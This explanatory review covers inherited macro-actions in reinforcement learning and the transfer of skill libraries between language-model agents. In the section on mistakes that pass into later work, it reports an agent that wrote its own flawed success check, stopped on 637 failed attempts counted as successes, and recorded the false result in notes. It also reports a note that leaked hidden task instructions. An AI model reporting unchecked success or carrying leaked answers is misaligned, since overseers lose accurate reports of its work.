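| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macros scored so far | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 50 |
| Average with A2C | 17.63 | 32.61 | 54.33 | 62.36 | 69.93 | 74.89 | 74.89 |
| Average with PPO | 38.03 | 48.40 | 49.78 | 52.63 | 53.28 | 53.28 | 53.28 |

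### Why the averages rise

Chang and colleagues conclude from such figures that later generations inherit good properties from their parents. But the averages would rise even without inheritance. The search picks the best eight from old and new macros together, so the average recorded score of a full pool can never fall.

Luck also raises the average. Each score comes from one training run, and a surviving macro keeps its score without being tested again. Suppose macro A would average 60 points over many runs and macro B only 50, but B scores 70 in a lucky run. B then outranks A for the rest of the search, and its extra 20 points count towards the average.

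To see how much luck could contribute, suppose all 50 macros were equally good and their scores followed a bell curve. The best eight of the first 16 would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the true value, and the best eight of all 50 about 1.5. The average would climb quickly and then level off, as it does in Breakout. But for luck to explain the whole 57-point rise with A2C, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 38 points, more than twice the average of the first eight macros, so the search probably did find better macros.

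That still doesn't show that good macros have good offspring, because 50 macros picked at random might have included some good ones too. A fairer test would compare the offspring of successful macros with random macros of the same length. The levelling-off is also weak evidence for Chang and colleagues' suggestion that the population has stabilised, because the last generation added only two new macros.

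Chang and colleagues then trained new agents with each winning macro for 100 million steps, using five random seeds, and found that the macros helped both A2C and PPO. These results are better evidence than the search scores because a lucky score during the search can't inflate them.

Some of the winning macros were very simple. In the racing game Enduro, the best macro for A2C was to press "fire" twice, which drives the car forward. Without it, A2C hardly learned to play in 100 million steps. Durugkar and colleagues had likewise found that repeating one action often worked about as well as a more varied macro.

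Repetition did not work as well in ViZDoom, a research platform where the agent sees three-dimensional mazes in first person. The search evolved the macro (forward, forward, turn right). Chang and colleagues compared it with (forward, forward, forward), the best macro that repeated one action three times. Early in training, the agent with the repeated action did worse than an agent with no macro, while the agent with the evolved macro did better. So the choice of actions mattered, although the evolved macro was selected from 50 candidates and the repeated one from far fewer.

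### New learners and harder mazes

To test whether a macro works with a different learner, Chang and colleagues gave the A2C macros to PPO agents and the PPO macros to A2C agents. They trained the new agents for 10 million steps on eight Atari games. The A2C macro differed from the PPO macro in every game, though some pairs were similar. In Breakout, A2C's macro was (left, left, do nothing, right) and PPO's was (left, do nothing, left, right).

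Chang and colleagues report that the borrowed macros helped in most cases, but they give learning curves and no figures for the size of the gain. They also did not compare the borrowed macros with random ones of the same length, so the new agents may have benefited from having any longer action, whatever it contained. A2C and PPO are closely related algorithms, so the test doesn't show whether a macro would help a very different kind of learner.

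The agents also all held each action for four frames of the game, whichever algorithm they used. If a new agent held each action for only two frames, the same macro would move it about half as far. For a new agent to inherit a macro, its actions must therefore match the original agent's in effect as well as in name.

For the second test, Chang and colleagues kept the learning algorithm and changed the task. They had evolved the ViZDoom macro on a task called Dense, where the agent starts at random places in the maze. Sparse and Very Sparse use fixed starting points, and Super Sparse adds rooms and corridors that put the goal farther away. All the agents used A2C with a curiosity module, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict well. The table shows how many steps trained agents took to reach the goal, averaged over 100 episodes.

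| | Dense | Sparse | Very Sparse | Super Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps without the macro | 120.43 | 157.46 | 237.45 | 405.63 |
| Steps with the macro | 94.52 | 139.69 | 161.82 | 223.95 |
| Change | −21.51% | −11.29% | −31.85% | −44.79% |

Only the last three columns test transfer, because the search had used Dense to choose the macro. Across these three tasks, the benefit grows with the distance to the goal. The macro helped the agent find a shorter route that the other agent had not learned, although an agent could follow the same route using only primitive actions.

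The agents also discounted rewards per choice instead of per time step. This made a distant goal worth more to an agent that used the macro, which may explain some of the gain.

These tests are stronger evidence for inheritance than the rising averages, because untrained agents used the macros under conditions that were not used to choose them. But the new tasks were similar to the old one. The agent still had to find a goal in a maze using the same movements, and a macro for walking forward and turning is likely to be useful in many mazes.

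### What the search costs

Scoring 50 macros for 5 million steps each takes 250 million steps. On Super Sparse, the agent with the macro finished learning after about 13 million steps, while the agent without it was only starting to learn at about 25 million, so the macro saved at least 12 million steps. If it saved that much on every new task, the total saved would match the steps used in the search after roughly 20 tasks at most.

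On easier tasks, an agent without the macro learns sooner, so the macro saves fewer steps and takes longer to make up for the steps used in the search. Searching for a macro makes little sense for a single task, because the search uses ten times as many steps as the agent without the macro needed before it began to learn on Super Sparse.

A shorter search might have been enough, since the winning ViZDoom macro appeared in generation 3, after at most 160 million steps. Stopping there would have reduced the number of reuses needed to about 13, but the researchers could not have known then that no later macro would do better. The agents in a generation can also train in parallel, which shortens the wait without reducing the computation.

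### Inheriting learned behaviour as well

A macro contains no information about when to use it, so every agent that inherits one has to learn this for itself. In *Evolutionary Development of Hierarchical Learning Structures*, Elfwing, Uchibe and colleagues (2007) passed on learned behaviour too. A simulated robot had to find a battery pack, pick it up and take it back to its nest. The researchers used MAXQ, which divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks, each with its own policy. These subtasks are closer to options than to macros.

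Genetic programming, which evolves tree-shaped structures, searched for a good hierarchy while MAXQ learned the policies within it. In MAXQ, a subtask can learn its policy independently of the larger task that calls it, so a subtask for approaching the nest, for example, can keep its learned policy when it moves to a new hierarchy.

Elfwing and colleagues call this Lamarckian evolution, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In Darwinian evolution, the alternative, a new individual inherits only the structure of the hierarchy and learns its policies from scratch.

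In the most difficult environment, the subtasks' policies could keep improving after the hierarchy had stopped changing. Elfwing concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007), that Lamarckian evolution can outperform Darwinian evolution when a task is hard enough that the robot must combine several basic behaviours to reach a subgoal. Both kinds of evolution pass on the hierarchy, so this comparison measures only the value of also inheriting learned policies.

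An inherited hierarchy may also suit only the environment where it evolved. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Automatic Construction of the Structure*, a short earlier study, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2003) evolved hierarchies for the same battery task in three arenas. The simplest arena produced a small, specialised hierarchy, and an arena full of obstacles produced the most complicated one. In the third, where walls surrounded the nest but the batteries lay in the open, the part of the hierarchy for returning to the nest changed. A robot that inherited the hierarchy from the simplest arena might therefore lack behaviour it would need in the others.

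Elfwing also describes a macro that later learners did not need. In a 2004 study, he and his colleagues had two robots learn to approach each other and "mate" by exchanging data. Macros that repeated an action for several steps made each robot more predictable to its partner, and the robots learned much better with them. The researchers concluded that macros were required.

In the thesis, Elfwing calls this conclusion premature. In later studies, the robots learned to mate without macros after the researchers changed the learning algorithm and, more importantly, let the robots represent their situation in finer detail. The macros had apparently made up for a weakness in the original learner. A macro that helps one agent may therefore not help a more capable successor, even on the same task.

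### Learning by watching earlier agents

An agent can also inherit behaviour without receiving any stored actions. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could watch their predecessors. A generation in this study is a group of newly trained agents, not a round of search over macros.

In the version of the method closest to passing on macros, each new agent starts with random weights and trains in an environment that also contains agents from the previous generation, which no longer learn. At first the new agent can always see them, but the chance of seeing them falls steadily to zero by the end of training. The new agent earns reward only for its own performance, not for imitation, so it has to learn how much to copy.

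One task was to reproduce a fixed sequence of digits by guessing the next digit at each step. After one generation had passed its behaviour to the next, the new agents outperformed an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations combined. On a route-planning task with 24 cities, the agents needed two generations to overtake an agent with five generations' worth of training, and later generations added little.

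In a third task, the agents had to visit coloured goals in the right order on a 7 × 7 grid. The order stayed the same throughout training, but the goals moved between episodes. Agents that learned from earlier generations again outperformed an agent that trained alone for the same total time.

This last task shows an advantage of watching a predecessor over inheriting a macro. In the digit task, the correct behaviour is a fixed sequence of primitive actions, so a programmer could pass it on as a macro. When the goals move, no fixed sequence works, but a new agent can still benefit from seeing which goal its predecessor visits next, because the order of the goals stays the same.

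But it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from inheritance. Cook and colleagues suggest that an agent training alone relies too heavily on its early experience and stops improving too soon. Starting again with random weights avoids this problem, even if the new agent inherits nothing. On the digit task, resetting the last two layers of a single agent's network also improved its performance. Combining resets with watching earlier agents worked better than either alone, so watching probably added a separate benefit.

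Selection may have contributed too. In the goal task, the researchers chose the best agent from each generation for the next one to watch. As in the search for macros, the next generation therefore benefited from this choice as well as from what its predecessors had learned.

Agents can also learn to rely too much on copying. In another version of the method, agents kept the same network weights but built a memory of each new task. The researchers first trained them alongside a demonstrator that had access to the answers but made some mistakes. On the digit task, agents trained with a very accurate demonstrator improved less over later generations, apparently because they had learned to depend on copying and explored too little.

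### Separating the macro from everything else

A direct test of an inherited macro would involve training three groups of new agents with the same learning algorithm, starting weights and training time. One group would have only primitive actions, another would also have the inherited macro, and the third would have primitive actions and a random macro of the same length. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the inherited sequence matters or whether any longer action would help. The test would also need tasks that were not used to choose the macro. Chang and colleagues did much of this, but they did not test random macros when they exchanged macros between A2C and PPO, or in the harder mazes.

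*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) uses a similar design to test a different inherited component. It studies AI agents that improve by modifying themselves, guided by a model that predicts the effect of each modification. The researchers developed this predictor on paper review and robotics tasks, then gave it to new agents that had to grade mathematics. They compared these agents with others that had an undeveloped predictor and with a baseline system called HyperAgents. The agents in all three groups were otherwise identical at the start, so only the predictor was passed on. The results supported using the predictor in the new domain, but they are not evidence about inherited macros, because a predictor is not a composite action.

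Even a useful set of macros can slow a new agent down, because it has to learn the value of each one. *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions* (2025) addresses this with a method that learns how similar macros are, so that experience with one also affects what the agent learns about related ones. For example, an agent that had just tried (forward, forward, turn right) could learn something about (forward, turn right) without trying it. This could make a large collection easier to inherit, as long as macros that look similar also have similar effects in the new task.

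## Passing skill libraries from one language model to another

A skill library is a set of files, so a language model can inherit one without retraining. One model writes skills from its experience, and researchers copy the files to a second model, which can then call the code or follow the instructions.

In the standard test, researchers freeze the library and give the second model tasks that weren't used to write it. The model attempts the tasks without the library, with it, and ideally with a library it wrote itself. If it scores 40% with no library, 55% with the borrowed one and 60% with its own, the borrowed library provides 15 of the 20 points that the model could have gained by writing its own. Without the third score, researchers can't tell whether the model could have written equally good skills itself.

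If the skills are written advice instead of code, a transfer test partly measures how well the receiving model follows instructions.

### One code library in six models

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a library made entirely of code. The method starts with records of successful runs. In one run from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent opened two drawers, then tried a desk and a bed before it found a book. In another, it tried two shelves and opened the same two drawers before it found a mug. A program that counted exact sequences would find the four steps that open the drawers but miss the search that both runs share.

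SKILL-DISCO looks for this shared structure in five stages:

1. A language model rewrites each run as a short program, with loops, conditions and variables in place of particular objects.
2. It splits each program into parts that achieve a subgoal, such as finding an object.
3. It groups parts that have the same structure and keeps those that recur across many runs.
4. It writes a specification for each, with a name, typed parameters and the conditions that must hold before and after.
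5. It writes a Python function to match, tests it on held-out tasks, and discards it if it still fails after several attempts.

The two searches become one function that visits locations in turn, opens those that can be opened, and takes the object once it is found. The number of steps depends on what the agent observes, so this skill is closer to an option than to a macro.

GPT-4o wrote five functions for ALFWorld and 20 for the mock websites of WebArena. Guo and colleagues gave these functions unchanged to six models, including GPT-4o itself. The table shows success rates in percent.

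| Model | ALFWorld, no library | ALFWorld, with library | WebArena, no library | WebArena, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2 | 91.0 | 10.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5 | 98.5 | 21.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 | 94.8 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o (author) | 96.3 | 99.3 | 23.9 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8 | 98.5 | 32.5 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0 | 98.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 |

With the library, Qwen3.5-9B solved 132 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, up from 73 without it. Guo and colleagues point out that this is more than the 129 (96.3%) GPT-4o solved without the library, but GPT-4o solved 133 with it. Qwen cost about a thirtieth as much per task as GPT-4o, not counting the cost of writing the library.

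The gains on WebArena were much smaller, and GPT-4o-mini did not improve. More than a fifth of GPT-4o's skill calls failed on WebArena, while none failed on ALFWorld. The study also lacks the third condition, since none of the other models wrote its own library for comparison.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the skills had to be code. When they gave GPT-4o written descriptions of the same procedures, it solved 97.0% of ALFWorld tasks, one task more than with no library, and needed just as many turns. With the functions, it needed about 11% fewer turns. GPT-4o was already close to a perfect score without a library, so the success rates are weak evidence about the difference between code and written descriptions.

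Skipping the grouping stage had a larger effect. When the researchers wrote skills from GPT-4o's individual successful runs, they got 43 overlapping functions, and the model's success rate fell to 53.0%, far below its rate with no skills.

### When another model's advice does harm

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) tested skills written as instructions and inserted in full into the model's prompt. The model attempts a set of training tasks, and an agent records recurring failures and successful strategies in a wiki. A second agent uses the wiki to propose one new or edited skill. The system keeps the change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks. The wiki also records rejected changes so that the second agent does not propose them again.

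The researchers tested five models on five benchmarks, giving them skills written by three models. The spreadsheet results, in percent, show how much it can matter which model wrote the skills.

| Receiving model | No skills | Own skills | Qwen3.5-4B's skills | Qwen3.6-27B's skills | Gemini 3.5 Flash's skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | (own) | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 | 33.6 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
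| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.8 | 81.7 | 40.6 | (own) | 76.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48.3 | 68.0 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5 | 76.6 | 18.1 | 63.4 | (own) |

Skills written by Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, helped that model but cut Gemini's success rate from 50.5% to 18.1%. This is negative transfer, in which a model does worse with another model's skills than with none. Tang and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. The skills included instructions to write Python commands on a single line and to follow certain rules for converting text. These workarounds kept Qwen from making errors, but they stopped Gemini from writing a complete script as it normally would. The skills also split diagnosis into many small checks, so Gemini ran out of tool calls before it finished.

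The same small model also wrote useful skills for mathematics, so a model's size is a poor guide to whether its skills will help other models. These skills raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%, close to the 72.6% it reached with its own skills. They raised Gemma's score from 33.9% to 73.1%, well above the 56.7% it reached with its own.

Severe negative transfer was also rare. Across the five benchmarks, models did better with borrowed skills than with none in 49 of 56 cases. Only three of the seven losses exceeded two points, and the two largest came from Qwen3.5-4B's spreadsheet skills. Models did better with borrowed skills than with their own in 23 of 54 comparisons, though some of these differences were small.

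A model may also write good advice that it can't follow. On questions about long documents, the skills that Qwen3.5-4B wrote lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. Small models tended to lose track of the search instructions and go back to their usual way of reading. Compiling the skills into code, as SIGIL does, might avoid this.

A model may score poorly with another model's skills because of the method that produced them, not because they suit only the model that wrote them. In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce skills by three methods and gave them to four weaker models. A skill in this study is knowledge added to the model's context, so it is closer to advice than to a composite action. Skills from the researchers' own method, which draws on documentation and websites, transferred well, as did skills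 from the Memento method. The models did worse with skills from the third method, AutoSkill, than with no skills.

Yan and colleagues suggest that AutoSkill's skills are tightly coupled to the model that wrote them. But Opus 4.6 didn't benefit from those skills either, scoring 24.7% with them and 25.5% without. In a separate test, GPT 5.2's score fell from 25.0% to 11.2% with AutoSkill. The skills may have been poor, in which case their failure is weak evidence about whether skills transfer between models.

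### Fitting advice to the model that follows it

If some advice suits only certain models, revising it for each one should help. *SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.5 writes instructions for a task and another model attempts the task with them. The system diagnoses what went wrong, and GPT-5.5 revises the instructions, for up to three rounds. The system keeps the version with the best result.

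GPT-5.5's first drafts of the skills helped four of the five models that used them, including GPT-5.5. The exception was Opus 4.7, which solved 55 of 206 tasks without skills and 47 with the drafts. The loss came entirely from tasks in software repositories, where its successes fell from 32 to 23. After three rounds of revision based on its own attempts, Opus solved 100 of the 206.

The researchers took 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved and gave its finished skills to four other models. All four did better with these skills than without any, and better still with skills revised for them. The researchers conclude that a revised skill contains both a reusable procedure and conventions that suit a particular model. GPT-5.5 wrote and revised the skills in the main experiments, so the advantage of the revised skills seems to come from watching the receiving model fail, not from having that model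 write its own skills.

Part of the advantage may also come from extra attempts. The system revises a skill on the same task used to score it, so a model with tailored skills gets up to four tries, while the borrowed skill stays fixed. But retrying probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. When GPT-5.5 freely rewrote its instructions after each failure, without the system's structured diagnosis, it solved 33 of 86 tasks, compared with 53 for the full method.

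### Separating inheritance from extra attempts

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of this problem, in which language models program robot arms. For each simulated task, the model has one hour, or two for the hardest group, to write and test a control program. The program then runs without the model from ten starting positions the model has never seen.

The main comparison is between Vanilla, in which the model starts every task with an empty library, and Lineage, in which it inherits the library from its previous task. After each task, the agent saves Python skills and written notes from its best program to the library. Nothing else carries over to the next task, which begins in a fresh workspace. The language model's weights never change.

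A lineage works through 7 simple manipulation tasks, 40 household tasks and 160 variations on them. It then moves either to 18 tasks in which the robot has a hidden hardware fault or to the 105 cluttered scenes of RoboLab, which uses a different simulator. The same model writes and inherits the library throughout, so the Lineage condition tests inheritance between tasks; Wang and colleagues tested inheritance between models separately.

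A third condition accounts for repeated attempts. It splits the time for a Vanilla session into three fresh attempts and keeps the best program. The advantage of a lineage over this best-of-three score can then be divided in two:

Lineage − best of three = (Vanilla − best of three) + (Lineage − Vanilla)

On RoboLab, Kimi K3 scored 6.4% with the best of three short attempts, 30.1% in one long session and 51.9% with its library. Of the 45.5-point gain over the short attempts, 23.7 points came from the longer session and 21.8 from the library. Kimi submitted a program in only 10% of its short attempts, so a comparison with those attempts alone would have made the library look about twice as useful.

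Luck also accounts for some apparent successes. Wang and colleagues examined 276 model-task pairs in which the model had failed the task in two full runs without a library (Vanilla). The model later had some success in 32.5% of these cases with a library, and in 22.5% in a third run without one. Most of the new successes would therefore have appeared in an ordinary rerun, and the library added ten percentage points.

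### Why libraries help most in the middle

The benefit of a library depends on how well the model does without one. Across five models and five groups of tasks, libraries added an average of 0.9 points where the model's baseline score was above 80%, 12.0 points where it was between 30% and 80%, and 3.0 points where it was below 30%. A curve fitted to the 25 results peaks at a baseline score of 43%.

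Models with intermediate success rates have the most to gain from a skill library, because they solve enough tasks to discover useful routines but fail often enough to need them. A model that nearly always succeeds has little to gain, and one that nearly always fails has few good programs to save and seldom uses those it saves. On RoboLab, DeepSeek V4 Flash used library code in only a fifth of its programs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash called most of its skills just once. Inkling-small, a still weaker model, had saved between zero and six skills after 47 tasks.

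Only two of the 25 results fall below 30%, so the evidence for the lower end is thin. The average gain in the middle group also depends heavily on one result, Gemini's 46.6-point gain on the robots with hidden faults, which comes from two library runs that differed widely. Without that result, the average would be about 9.5 points.

This pattern comes from models using their own libraries. SKILL-DISCO's results suggest that a weak model may gain more from skills a stronger model wrote, since it doesn't have to discover them.

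### GPT-5.6 Sol with other models' libraries

GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception to the pattern. It scored 46.9% on RoboLab without a library, near the point where libraries usually help most, but its own library lowered the score to 42.4%. To find out whether the problem was the model or the library, Wang and colleagues gave it libraries that other models had written, which it could not add to. For each task, it received the library as it stood just before the other model attempted that task, so the library contained no lessons from it. The researchers ran all 105 tasks three times with each library. The table shows the success rates in percent.

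| Model using the library | No library | Own library | Kimi K3's library | Claude Opus 5's library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.9 | 42.4 | 55.7 | 60.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.1 | 51.9 | (own) | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.9 | 68.0 | not tested | (own) |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained 13.7 points from Opus's library and 8.8 from Kimi's, so it was clearly able to use a library. Kimi did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol when neither had a library, but it wrote a more useful library than GPT-5.6 Sol did. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better with Kimi's library than Kimi itself did.

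The libraries' contents may explain this. Programs failed most often at grasping. Among failed attempts in which the program recorded the gripper's width, the gripper had closed on nothing in 78%. Kimi had saved routines for gripping objects, such as turning the gripper to line up with an object and measuring how far it had closed. GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly saved ways to locate objects, with few checks on whether it had grasped them. In the failures that the researchers inspected, GPT-5.6 Sol reused thresholds and distances from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them when they didn't work in a new scene.

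Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol only one selected library from each of the other models, and they didn't test any other model as a recipient. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol's library to Opus or Kimi would have shown whether its skills were bad for every model or only for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each library also combined code with notes, so it isn't clear which helped more.

### General procedures and local fixes

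The skills that transferred best did a small job that many tasks needed. In one RoboLab task, the robot had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a library, Kimi's program turned the gripper to match the banana's recorded orientation, but the fingers came down on top of the banana, and the program failed from all ten starting positions. With a library, it used a skill from an earlier banana task to find the banana's long axis and pinch across it, and it succeeded from all ten positions.

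Opus wrote another such skill to pinch a bowl by the rim because the bowl was wider than the gripper, and 66 later programs used it. About half of Opus's programs on the first part of RoboLab used skills from the earlier simulator, mainly for controlling movement and gripping objects. Solutions to whole tasks did not carry over in this way.

A general program is still limited by the routines it can call. In a separate experiment, Opus practised in RoboLab without instructions and wrote one program to handle whatever task it later received. As its library grew, the program's success rate in scenes where it had never practised rose from 5.8% to 22.5%. At the end, the program succeeded in these scenes 52% of the time on tasks that needed only routines that already worked somewhere, and 1% of the time on tasks that needed a routine that had never worked.

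Clear parameters make a routine easier for another model to reuse. SKILL-DISCO's search function takes the object as an argument, so a model can use it to look for a mug as well as a book. GPT-5.6 Sol's saved distances couldn't be adapted in this way. Qwen3.5-4B's spreadsheet advice applied to every spreadsheet, but it addressed a weakness that Gemini didn't have.

Fixes for a particular robot can be just as narrow. Wang and colleagues ran programs that models had written for one hardware fault on the same task under other faults. These programs did about as well as ones written before the models had encountered any faults. When models practised in RoboLab without instructions, Kimi averaged 36.5% with a library from before the faulty-hardware tasks and 12.9% with a library that also covered them. Opus did slightly better with the extra experience, so a longer history may help one model and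 hinder another, though Kimi's results with the second library varied widely.

### Mistakes that pass into later work

A library can also preserve a false belief. In one run without instructions or outside scoring, Opus wrote its own test for whether the robot had put an object in the right place. It set up the test using 16 attempts, three of which had failed. In all three failures, the object happened not to move, so none of the attempts included an object that had moved to the wrong place.

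The test went on to classify 699 attempts as successful, but 637 of them (91%) had failed. Opus stopped when the test reported success, so it did not try again to grasp the object in those attempts. Opus recorded the result in its notes as a fact, and every later session inherited it. This run scored 4.6% overall, while two runs with the same setup but no such test scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

Here Opus inherited its own mistake. The WikiSkill result shows that harmful advice can also pass between different models, although Qwen3.5-4B's workarounds were not mistakes for Qwen3.5-4B itself. Neither study measured whether a different model would detect an error like Opus's or rely on the saved note as Opus did.

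Tests before release catch only some bad skills. OpenSkill's agents write their own tests from public sources and revise each skill until it passes. Yan and colleagues compared the results with hidden tests on 84 tasks. The skill passed the agent's own tests on 58 tasks, but on 25 of those the agent scored zero on the hidden tests. A description that doesn't match the skill, like those found in the audits of published skills, would make such failures harder for the next model to spot.

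Libraries can carry over answers as well as errors. While preparing the experiments without instructions, Wang and colleagues found that one of Opus's notes quoted a hidden instruction word for word. A later version of the library matched 27 of the 160 instructions in one group of tasks. They couldn't use that version because a model given it would have known some of the tasks in advance.

They recommend recording where each note came from so that a later agent can recheck it. They also advise against letting an agent stop on the basis of its own test unless an independent check confirms the result.

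### Libraries and newer releases

Most of these tests pass skills between models from about the same period. But when a company replaces a model, the new release may no longer need the old one's skills.

SKILL-DISCO includes the closest test of passing a skill library from one language model to another. GPT-4o's library raised the success rate of GPT-5-chat, a later OpenAI model, from 91.0% to 98.5% on ALFWorld and from 32.5% to 37.0% on WebArena. GPT-5-chat also needed fewer turns on both benchmarks. These are useful gains, but GPT-5-chat didn't write its own library, so the test doesn't show whether reusing the old library was better than writing a new one.

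WikiSkill also passes advice from Qwen3.5-4B to a newer release, Qwen3.6-27B. With this advice, the newer model improved on four of the five benchmarks. Its score on the fifth, spreadsheets, barely changed, although its own skills doubled that score. The newer model is also nearly seven times as large, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a newer release from the effect of size.

In SEAR, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replaced the older V4 Flash for the tasks with hidden faults. It scored 77.8% on them without a skill library and 88.6% with one. These scores don't show how much of the gain, if any, came from skills that V4 Flash had written.

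In these studies, skills also pass from one model to another only once. A company might keep a library through several releases, with each model adding skills before the next takes over. The library could accumulate useful routines, but also fixes for faults that only the first model had. To measure this, researchers would need to compare the accumulated library with a new one written by the latest model, and retest old skills after each change.
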